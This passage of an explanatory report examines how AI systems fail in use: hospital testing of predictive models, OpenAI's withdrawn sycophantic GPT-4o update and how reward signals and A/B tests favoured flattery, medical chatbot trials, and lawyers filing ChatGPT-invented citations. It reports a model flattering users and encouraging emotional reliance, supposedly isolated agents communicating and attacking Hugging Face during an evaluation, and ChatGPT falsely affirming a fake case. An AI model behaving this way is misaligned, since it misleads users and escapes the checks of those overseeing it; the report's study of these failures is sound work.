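The figures were better in the next year's survey, which Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues analysed for the US government in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (2025). By 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive models. Among those, 82% had tested at least some of their models for accuracy, and 71% had tested all or most of them, up from 63% a year earlier. The share that had tested all or most of their models for bias rose from 44% to 57%. Only 58% monitored or re-evaluated all or most of their models after putting them into use.

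In the 2024 survey, 15% of hospitals using predictive models answered "don't know" when asked whether they had tested the models for accuracy. The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology, usually its chief information officer. In three-quarters of hospitals, more than one group or person was accountable for evaluating models, most often a special committee or the heads of departments. Sharing this responsibility could bring in useful expertise, but it could also let each group assume that another has done the work.

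The survey can't show how good the tests were. A hospital that repeated the Colorado study could truthfully report that it had tested the model on its own patients and found it moderately accurate. But it would discover the timing problem only if someone thought to compare the alarms with doctors' orders. Without knowledge of leakage, a hospital can test the model and still miss the failure.

Lack of knowledge is only one reason hospitals skip testing. Nong and colleagues suggest several reasons, which the Association of Health Care Journalists lists in *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. Some hospitals may underestimate the possible harm or lack technical skill, and training could address both. Others may be put off by the cost, see no financial benefit, or believe that nobody requires them to test. Even after training its staff, such a hospital might have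 no budget for testing.

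## OpenAI's release and withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, that was so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI had designed the training itself, employed specialists in how the model behaves, and could run almost any test it liked, so a shortage of money or expertise can't explain the release.

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user, even when this makes its answers less accurate. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reports that when one user jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the update also fuelled people's anger and urged them to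 act on impulse. The company's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, states that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

### Several small changes at once

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes replies, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Some signals measure whether a reply is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects how the model behaves after training.

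For each update, OpenAI's engineers test many small changes separately, then combine the promising ones. The April update included changes to how the model used feedback, memory and newer data. One of them added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that each change looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. If so, the failure was typical of complex systems, because it came from how the changes combined.

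In its shorter account, OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries were likewise told that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. OpenAI didn't give these weights in either account or describe an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed.

### How a model learns to please

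Suppose a user writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks for help with a quiz about it. One in five of the model's draft replies goes along with the mistake, and the rest correct it. A scoring program trained on users' ratings gives the agreeable drafts slightly higher scores.

Suppose the system writes several drafts and sends the one with the highest score. If the scoring program scores agreeable drafts even slightly higher, the user gets an agreeable reply whenever at least one draft agrees, because only the order of the scores matters. With *N* drafts, the chance of this is 1 − 0.8^*N*, which is 20% with one draft, 59% with four and 97% with sixteen.

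Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, but it changes the model itself. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse an idealised version in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. In this version, training multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(β*r*), where *r* is the reward and β is how strongly training favours high rewards, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If agreeing with the mistake about Sydney earns a reward of 1 and correcting it earns 0, the chance of agreement rises from 20% to 40% when β is 1, and to 65% when β is 2. If correcting it earns more than agreeing, the same training makes the model less sycophantic. If the original model never agrees with the mistake, the probability of agreement stays at zero.

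To find out how often rewards favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added pressure from the user, such as a wrong answer the user believed. They generated 64 agreeable replies and 64 corrections for each question, and scored them with publicly available programs. The agreeable replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger set of drafts made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others. OpenAI's reward signals may behave differently.

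People don't always prefer agreement, however. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026), a study from Meta, examined three large collections of human judgements about chatbot replies. In each, people preferred the more agreeable of two replies more often, but by margins of only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Agreement was also often appropriate, because the user was right.

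The results depended on who was judging. When a user made an unjustified claim about morals or relationships, the margin in favour of agreement was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on replies. It was −2.3 points in a dataset of comparisons made by annotators in five countries. ChatGPT's thumbs-up button is more like Chatbot Arena, since the person rating the reply is the one who asked the question. Shapira and colleagues suspect that such ratings make models more sycophantic, because people tend to rate agreement with their mistaken beliefs highly, but they didn't test this.

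### What the checks measured

Before the release, OpenAI put the update through four main kinds of check.

| Check | What it measured | Could it reveal sycophancy? |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Performance on fixed sets of prompts, covering maths, coding, chat and personality | None of them tracked it |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly whether a malicious user could get harmful help, plus replies on topics such as suicide and health | Only by chance |
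| Hands-on testing | How the replies felt to experienced model designers | Yes, if a tester noticed it |
| A/B test | Whether a small group of users liked the new version, and how they used it | No, because flattery could raise the score |

In an A/B test, a company gives different versions of a product to different users and compares the results. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and patterns of use. The version that did best was called HH inside the company. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

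Suppose 100 people ask each version about a bad business plan. The old version explains the plan's weaknesses, and 60 people give it a thumbs-up. The new version praises the plan, and 75 people do. The test shows a 15-point improvement, even though the advice is worse. OpenAI had used people's approval both to train the model and to judge the result, so the test could not reveal a fault in training on approval.

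The hands-on testers were therefore the most likely to notice the problem. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions were enough to hold back an update that had scored well. It released the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

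### Good scores and a missing test

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so good results on its other tests could not rule it out. To see how the reasoning went wrong, suppose a manager thinks there is a 20% chance that an update is too sycophantic, and the update then scores well on maths. A sycophantic version is just as likely to be good at maths as any other, so the manager's estimate should stay at 20%.

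The update then wins its A/B test. Say a sycophantic version has an 80% chance of winning, because people enjoy flattery, and any other version has a 50% chance. The manager's estimate should now go up:

(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 29%

If testers then say that the model feels off, and they are three times as likely to say this about a sycophantic version, the estimated probability that the model is sycophantic should rise to about 55%. The exact figures don't matter much. Winning an A/B test is evidence, though weak, that a model flatters people, so a manager who is reassured by the result has changed the estimate in the wrong direction.

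Testing directly for sycophancy would not have been hard. Researchers commonly ask a model a neutral question, ask it again with the user's mistaken belief attached, and compare the answers. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's competitors, had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI might also have arrived at such a test through a hazard analysis of what could go wrong when training rewards a model for gaining approval.

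### What the staff already knew

Some people at OpenAI understood this failure mode. The Model Spec, the company's published guidelines for its models, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI admits that this work had not become part of its release process.

OpenAI and its employees give different impressions of how clear the warning was. The company writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate people in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion never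 became a formal finding. OpenAI has an interest in describing the warning as vague, and the employees' version is hard to check because some of them spoke anonymously.

On either account, the product team had test data to weigh against the testers' opinion, and no rule required the company to delay a launch because experienced people were uneasy. User return rates had also become an important measure of success for ChatGPT, so the A/B result was good news for the business. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, said that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

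The release process therefore explains the decision to launch the update better than ignorance of sycophancy does. More training for the testers would have made little difference, since they had noticed that something was wrong. A short lesson in what an A/B test can and can't rule out might have helped the managers, and some of their colleagues could have taught it. Showing a sycophancy score beside the A/B result, or allowing testers to delay a launch, would have been more dependable.

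### Four days in April

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users immediately complained about the flattery. By Sunday the company had decided the update was not good enough, and late that night it changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

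OpenAI withdrew the update much faster than hospitals responded to the flaws in Epic's first sepsis alarm, partly because OpenAI controlled the product and could replace it for everyone at once, and partly because users could easily see that the chatbot was praising absurd ideas. Milder sycophancy is harder to notice, particularly for someone who hopes the praise is deserved.

The restored version, from late March, was also too sycophantic, though less so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that recent updates had left ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and this version was one of those updates. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding.

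The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The cases don't establish that sycophancy caused the crises, and most probably involved other versions of ChatGPT, since the update was available for only a few days. But they show why OpenAI had to treat flattery as more than an annoyance. The company wrote in May 2025 that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use it had not seen as much a year earlier and had not made a primary focus.

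OpenAI promised several changes to its release process, none of which involves teaching staff about sycophancy. It would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to hands-on testing. Problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could block a launch even if the A/B results were good. Some updates would go first to volunteers, and release notes would describe known limitations.

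### Whether later models flatter less

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. This time it scored replies for sycophancy during training and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of conversations, GPT-4o had a sycophancy score of 0.145, while the two main GPT-5 models scored 0.052 and 0.040, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). In early tests with real users, the faster of the two models gave sycophantic replies less often than GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

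These are large improvements, and the figures from real users are particularly encouraging because they come from a random sample of replies. But a model trained on a sycophancy score may learn to score well without becoming more candid. Outside tests would help to settle this. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a test by psychiatrists at Stanford University and the organisation Common Sense Media, who found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems but missed harmful patterns in long conversations. That test measured how the model handled distress, which is related to sycophancy but not the same.

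Some users found GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI soon made it "warmer and friendlier", with touches such as "Good question". By then the company had internal tests for sycophancy, and these found no rise, according to its announcement (quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on its developer forum). But the commercial pressure continued. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

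Bhattacharjee and colleagues later gave 14 models, including GPT-5.2, messages designed to tempt them into agreeing when they shouldn't. The models' rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from under 0.2% to almost 48%, so a high rate is avoidable. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised the rate in every model, by an average of seven percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles described invented people and the messages were deliberately difficult, so these figures don't show how often chatbots flatter real users. They do suggest that OpenAI was right to suspect that memory contributed to the April failure.

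Sycophancy has been more persistent than many other faults in LLMs. A Stanford University study, which Губайловский describes in the Russian news article *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, found that almost half of the known weaknesses of LLMs disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them. Sycophancy was one of three that got worse. OpenAI was still working on it in 2026. Four weeks after releasing GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, the company replaced the model with a version that a research lead said was better on sycophancy, among other things (Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality*).

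OpenAI's models therefore probably flatter people much less than HH did, but the company has not eliminated the problem. It also faces more outside scrutiny. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed its records on sycophancy, child safety and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a newer kind of release test that comes closer to what the company needed in April 2025. OpenAI takes recent conversations from users who allow this, strips out identifying details, and removes the old model's last reply. The new model writes a replacement, and a grading program checks it for particular kinds of bad behaviour. The grade doesn't depend on whether the user would have liked the reply, so flattery can't improve the result.

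In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared such forecasts with what happened after several GPT-5 models were released. When the frequency of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast had the direction right 84% of the time. For 13 of these changes, they could compare the new method with OpenAI's existing tests, which use deliberately difficult conversations. The new method had the direction right for 12 and the existing tests for seven.

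The method was much less successful at forecasting emotional reliance, a behaviour closely related to sycophancy in which a model encourages a user to depend on it in a harmful way. GPT-5.2 did this in 12.6 of every 100,000 replies. The method forecast a small fall to 10.6 for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 32.1. A manager who relied on the forecast would have expected slightly fewer of these harmful replies and got two and a half times as many.

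Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, which engineers may be able to reduce. A limitation that matters more for sycophancy is that the new model writes only one reply in each conversation, so the test can't follow a user and a chatbot as they encourage each other over several weeks. Sycophancy is also not one of the 20 behaviours the study tracked, although emotional reliance and the reinforcement of delusions are. OpenAI could choose to add it.

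OpenAI has also had to tighten its testing. In August 2026 the independent evaluator METR reported, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, that supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated with one another during a July evaluation. Some of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes stricter controls on training and evaluation that the company introduced after that incident. New models of this class must pass behavioural tests before staff can use them widely, and OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements until it did.

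## The public asks chatbots for medical advice

Someone who wakes at night with chest pain and asks a chatbot what to do can't test it as a hospital can test a sepsis alarm, and has only the reply to go on. In a 2026 poll cited in *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026), 32% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional.

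LLMs already score well on medical licensing exams, but those scores don't show that their knowledge reaches the people who ask them for advice. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK.

### Ten invented patients

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions such as gallstones, pneumonia and hay fever. In one, bleeding around the brain gives a 20-year-old student a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Each scenario also included details unrelated to the illness, so participants had to work out what mattered.

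The doctors revised each scenario until they agreed on the best of five actions, which ranged from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

Participants imagined being the patient in up to two scenarios. For each, they chose an action and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned them to one of four groups, each of which gave 600 responses. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, without knowing which. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Bean and colleagues counted the conditions in a response as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list, even if others were wrong.

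### Where the right answer got lost

Bean and colleagues also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, which shows what the models could do without a participant in between.

| Who named the conditions | Share of cases with a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model, given the full scenario | 94.9% on average |
| Chatbot, in conversation with a participant | 66% to 73%, depending on the model |
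| Participant, after using a chatbot | Under 34.5% |
| Participant in the control group | 47% |

The control group's figure comes from heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*.

In conversation, the chatbots failed to name a relevant condition in roughly a quarter of the cases where the same models would have named one if given all the facts. Participants then left the relevant condition out of their final answers after nearly half of the conversations that mentioned one, even assuming that every correct final answer came from the chatbot.

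Choosing the right action matters more for a patient's safety. Participants chose the best action in about 43% of cases, compared with 20% expected from guessing, and the groups with chatbots did no better or worse than the control group. The models were also weaker at this, averaging 56.3% when given the full scenario, so better communication alone would still have left many participants with the wrong advice.

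All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. The chatbots didn't measurably make this worse, but people who used them were less likely than the control group to name the serious conditions a doctor would want to rule out.

### What went wrong in the conversations

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the information the model needed. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked.

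One participant with the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. All three can point to gallstones, but someone who doesn't know that has no particular reason to mention them. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) attributes about half of the mistakes to user error. That seems harsh, since in a clinic the doctor is supposed to ask. Perrow criticised a similar habit of blaming the operator for a problem in the system.

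People realise their descriptions might be inadequate. In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), a study of 15 users, one man listed his symptoms first, then their timing and severity, because his doctor usually focused on those. Three participants checked their wording or borrowed terms from sources they trusted. These habits are sensible but can't reveal a missing fact that the user doesn't know is relevant.

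The chatbots also made mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, they started with correct suggestions and added wrong ones after the participant gave more details. In two others, the reply focused on a single unimportant term, such as "Saudi Arabia". One chatbot gave a participant a partial American phone number and recommended calling the Australian emergency number.

In one alarming example, two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The chatbot advised the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is a classic warning sign of bleeding around the brain. Bean and colleagues present the different advice as inconsistency in response to similar messages, but the chatbot's failure to ask the first participant how the headache began was arguably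 a bigger fault.

Participants struggled to recognise the right condition when a chatbot suggested it. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly more than if they had picked from the chatbots' suggestions at random.

Some participants were more skilful. One corrected Llama 3 after it misinterpreted the symptoms of a kidney stone. Another held back some information and used it later to check the chatbot's suggestions. Training might help more people do this, although the trial didn't test whether such tactics work in general.

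### Too little trust or too much

Bean and colleagues found signs of both underreliance and overreliance. Many participants dropped correct suggestions, while one explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Neither term fits a participant who left out a vital symptom, because the chatbot then gave them no correct answer to accept or reject.

To measure the two errors properly, researchers need to know what people thought before they got advice. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* describes a trial that recorded this. Participants judged how urgently a case needed care, consulted either ChatGPT or the question-based symptom checker Ada, and then judged the case again.

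When Ada gave wrong advice to participants who had been right, they kept their answer in 21 of 29 cases and overrelied on Ada in the other eight. When it gave correct advice to participants who had been wrong, they switched to the correct answer in only 63 of 170 cases and underrelied on it in the other 107. The pattern was the same with ChatGPT.

A general warning not to trust medical software could have prevented some of the eight errors, but it might have added to the 107. A less accurate tool would change the balance because it would give people more wrong advice to accept. Users therefore need to know which advice to trust, and general trust or suspicion won't help them work that out.

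Users may not learn the limits of chatbots from experience either. After the trial by Bean and colleagues, people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend LLMs to friends or family for medical purposes, even though they had been no better than that group at choosing an action and worse at naming conditions. They seem to have lacked feedback, because a fluent and helpful conversation gives the user no sign that an ordinary web search would have worked better.

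### Exam scores and simulated patients

Developers often measure a model's medical knowledge with MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing exam questions. Bean and colleagues selected 236 of its questions on conditions relevant to their scenarios. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for a human. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions about a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the participants who used it got the scenario right.

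People using the model could be expected to do somewhat worse than the model alone. The bigger problem for a developer is that the benchmark scores had almost no correlation with the participants' results. For example, a high score on questions about pneumonia did little to predict whether the chatbot would help someone with pneumonia.

An exam question supplies the relevant facts in precise language and offers a short list of answers. It can test whether a model can identify what a sudden headache may mean, but not whether the model will prompt the user for details of the headache's onset, or whether a worried user will notice the important sentence in a long reply.

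Simulated patients did much better than the human participants, even though simulating a patient seems close to real use. Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o in place of each participant and told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge. In 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right action 57.3% of the time.

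The simulated patients also behaved too uniformly. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one. Their results only weakly predicted which scenarios people would find difficult. With GPT-4o as the chatbot, if simulated patients scored ten points higher on one scenario than on another, human participants scored only about three points higher. For naming conditions, the simulated patients' scores had no relationship to people's scores. One likely reason is that an LLM can turn a written scenario into a clear, complete message more reliably than most people can.

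A manager deciding whether to release a medical chatbot could therefore have good results from both kinds of test and not know that it fails with users. Bean and colleagues recommend testing with a diverse group of real people before release. They paid each participant £2.25, about £2,900 in total for the 1,298 people in the final sample. The doctors' time, recruitment fees and staff would add to the cost, but a large company could easily afford such a trial.

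A company shouldn't assume that users with more expertise would solve the problem, because medical knowledge evidently isn't enough to use a chatbot's advice well. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors helped by an LLM diagnosed cases only slightly better than doctors without it, and both groups did worse than the LLM alone.

### Newer models and ChatGPT Health

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, using models that are now out of date. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Star that the company had phased out the model in the study, and that its newer models were much less likely to make common mistakes. This is a reasonable objection to using the trial's percentages to measure current chatbots, but it concerns only the models' answers, and much of the loss in accuracy occurred after a chatbot had given a correct answer. Bean and colleagues think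 it is unclear whether better models will help users or just widen the gap between how well a model performs alone and how well people perform when using it.

HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* reports an experiment in which researchers entered each case into GPT-5 several times without changing it. In 42% of cases, the advice was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. A user who asks once can't see this variation.

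The most widely reported test was of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested its triage recommendations, meaning its advice on how urgently a patient needs care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote 60 cases and presented each in 16 versions, which varied details such as the patient's race and whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms.

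ChatGPT Health rated 51.6% of emergencies as less urgent than they were, advising patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. According to Healthcare Brew (2026), it also told 64% of the patients who only needed to rest at home to do more, such as make a doctor's appointment.

The figure for emergencies comes from only four of the 60 cases. These covered severe asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. Each case had 16 versions, which produced 64 replies in total. Of these, 33 were not urgent enough, and 28 of those 33 concerned asthma. A peer reviewer pointed out that the variations had little effect on most replies, so the total of 960 replies made the test look more extensive than it was.

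Ramaswamy and colleagues responded by adding four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and ChatGPT Health did well on them. One of the researchers, Girish Nadkarni, told OPB in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that ChatGPT had trouble with more complicated cases, when it had to judge how long a patient could safely wait.

### The dispute over test format

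OpenAI called the study misleading. A spokesperson told Medical Economics that the company had designed ChatGPT Health for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not to give a verdict from a single message. The test's instructions did prevent such conversations by requiring ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters, from A (stay at home) to D (go to an emergency department immediately), even if it would normally have asked a question first.

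In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues examined how much these instructions mattered. They had no access to ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they gave the 60 original cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They also had an LLM rewrite the cases in language a patient might use, and a doctor checked that the facts and urgency stayed the same.

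| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct, all 60 cases | Not urgent enough, four emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with the original instructions | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's language | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's language | One of four letters | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy changed by only a few points, but the share of emergencies that the models appeared to underestimate tripled between the first row and the third. In the third row, every emergency reply graded as not urgent enough still advised the patient to see someone soon, typically the same day. For ketoacidosis without test results, a typical reply told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to an emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. The LLMs that graded the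 replies had to reduce this advice to one letter, and they often chose C, which meant seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

The effect wasn't always in the same direction. In a separate experiment with an asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text replies, but in none of 25 when it had to answer by picking a letter. An early version of the replication, released in March 2026, had concluded that natural messages restore the models' performance. Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew that as a general claim after testing the original cases.

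Given their results, 51.6% is a poor estimate of how often a chatbot would misdirect people in a real emergency. The results don't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, since it may behave differently from the six models. On one asthma case that gave only symptoms and medical history, ChatGPT Health chose C in 15 of 16 replies, and the six models also usually rated the case below an emergency. But the doctor who audited the replication doubted that an emergency department was the only acceptable answer, so part of the apparent error may be disagreement between doctors.

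Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their error rate is probably a lower bound, because real users give messier and less complete information. That fits what Bean and colleagues found about first messages. But real users can also answer the chatbot's questions, which the test didn't allow, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

About 60% of the free-text replies made the advice depend on something the model didn't know, such as a glucose reading. A careful doctor might talk this way, but it leaves the patient to carry out the plan. Participants in the trial by Bean and colleagues often failed to identify the right medical condition from a conversation with a chatbot, so some people would probably miss the instruction that applied to them. Neither Ramaswamy's team nor Fraile Navarro's had members of the public read the replies and decide what to do.

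### Real symptoms and chatbots that ask first

Participants who act out a scenario aren't in pain or afraid, and they have less reason to read a reply carefully. They also can't notice anything the scenario leaves out, whereas a real patient can press on their stomach and say where it hurts. These differences could make a chatbot look better or worse in a study than in real use.

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study and the largest with real symptoms, suggests that the design of the conversation matters a great deal. It recruited 13,917 people through the Fitbit app between June 2025 and April 2026. Participants described their own symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot, chosen at random. In one version, the user led the conversation, as in most consumer chatbots. The other four drew out more information by asking follow-up questions.

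Breda and colleagues checked whether the chatbot's top five suggestions included a diagnosis that participants reported getting from a health professional. The four versions that questioned users were 27.6% more accurate on average than the one that let users lead. Whether these versions used standard questions from medical training or chose their own made little difference. In 517 cases, the chatbot's suggestions were also more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversations, although the doctors couldn't examine the patient or ask their own questions.

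These impressive results come from people with real health problems and suggest that a chatbot can recover much of the information that users leave out. But only 1,228 participants reported a professional diagnosis, and Breda and colleagues measured the chatbot's suggestions, not what users concluded from them. A user with five possible diagnoses still has to decide which matters and whether to see a doctor, and Bean and colleagues found the larger loss at that stage.

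The trial of Ada and ChatGPT did measure users' decisions, and it found that Ada improved them. People who consulted Ada went from 53.2% correct to 64.5%, while those who consulted ChatGPT stayed at about 54%. Most of the improvement with Ada came from cases that needed only self-care, where accuracy rose from 13.1% to 36.9%. With ChatGPT, accuracy on those cases fell from 16.3% to 8.1%, so more people would have sought care they didn't need. Both groups also became better at spotting emergencies, but the changes were not statistically significant. Ada differs from ChatGPT in many ways, so the trial can't show that Ada's questions caused the improvement.

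Syfrah (2025), a larger trial, may give a clearer answer, but its registry entry gives no results. The Chinese study, completed in July 2025, was designed to recruit 6,360 members of the public and compare DeepSeek, a Chinese LLM, with ordinary search engines. Participants answered before and after using their tool, so the data could show whether they relied on it too much or too little.

Many general chatbots still give advice before they ask questions. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) tested three models in July 2026 with four invented patients whose first messages were short and vague. One patient wrote about throwing up and suspected food poisoning. The patient later mentioned having diabetes and skipping an insulin dose, which suggested ketoacidosis. In their first replies, all three models started with home care and warning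 signs, and none asked about long-term illnesses or medication.

In nine of the 12 conversations across the four cases, the models gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. They were better at correcting dangerous plans, such as going to sleep despite the symptoms, which they did in eight of the nine conversations where a patient mentioned one. Hua and colleagues then added a short instruction to ask the most important questions first, and the models stopped giving early self-care advice. But only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illnesses or medication at the start. *CARE-BENCH* found a similar limit in 11 models. When the right step was to ask for more information, only 33.5% of replies made that request their main message, even after an instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented.

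Users could learn to mention when a symptom began, what illnesses they have and what medicines they take, and to tell the chatbot to question them before it gives advice. But someone in pain at night may forget, and a developer can build the questions in for everyone. The decision to release a chatbot without these questions therefore matters at least as much as what its users know.

Developers may have little commercial reason to make chatbots ask about a user's situation. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) compared a chatbot that did this with an ordinary one. The 130 participants tried both with their own health questions. The chatbot that asked questions did better overall, but participants were neutral about which they would prefer for a future search. A company that judges the two versions by whether users come back may see no advantage in the one that asks.

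## Lawyers and invented citations, 2023 to 2026

Lawyers keep citing court decisions that chatbots invented. These decisions are examples of *hallucination*, which is false content that an LLM presents as fact. Unlike a patient at home, who has no easy way to check a chatbot's medical advice, a lawyer can look up a decision in minutes. American federal courts also require a reasonable inquiry into the law before anyone files a brief.

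The best-known case began when Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. In March 2023, Mata's law firm filed a brief arguing that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline, and cited several court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Judge P. Kevin Castel described what happened in his sanctions order, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023).

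### "Like a super search engine"

The lawyer had practised for about 30 years, always in state courts. His firm had limited access to federal cases through the research service Fastcase, and no account with Westlaw or LexisNexis, the main legal databases. He had never used ChatGPT but had heard about it from the press and his family, and assumed it was "like a super search engine".

He first told ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy pauses the deadline. The reply was that it does, but it cited no cases. He then asked for "case law in support", specific holdings and "more cases", and got summaries and excerpts of invented court decisions.

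He did try to check ChatGPT's cases. He confirmed two on Fastcase but couldn't find one called *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. He supposed it might be unpublished or hard to get. "I just never thought it could be made up," he told the court. He also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it replied that the case existed and was on Westlaw and LexisNexis. His first statement implied that this answer had misled him. He later said he had asked only after the court threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the case was invented.

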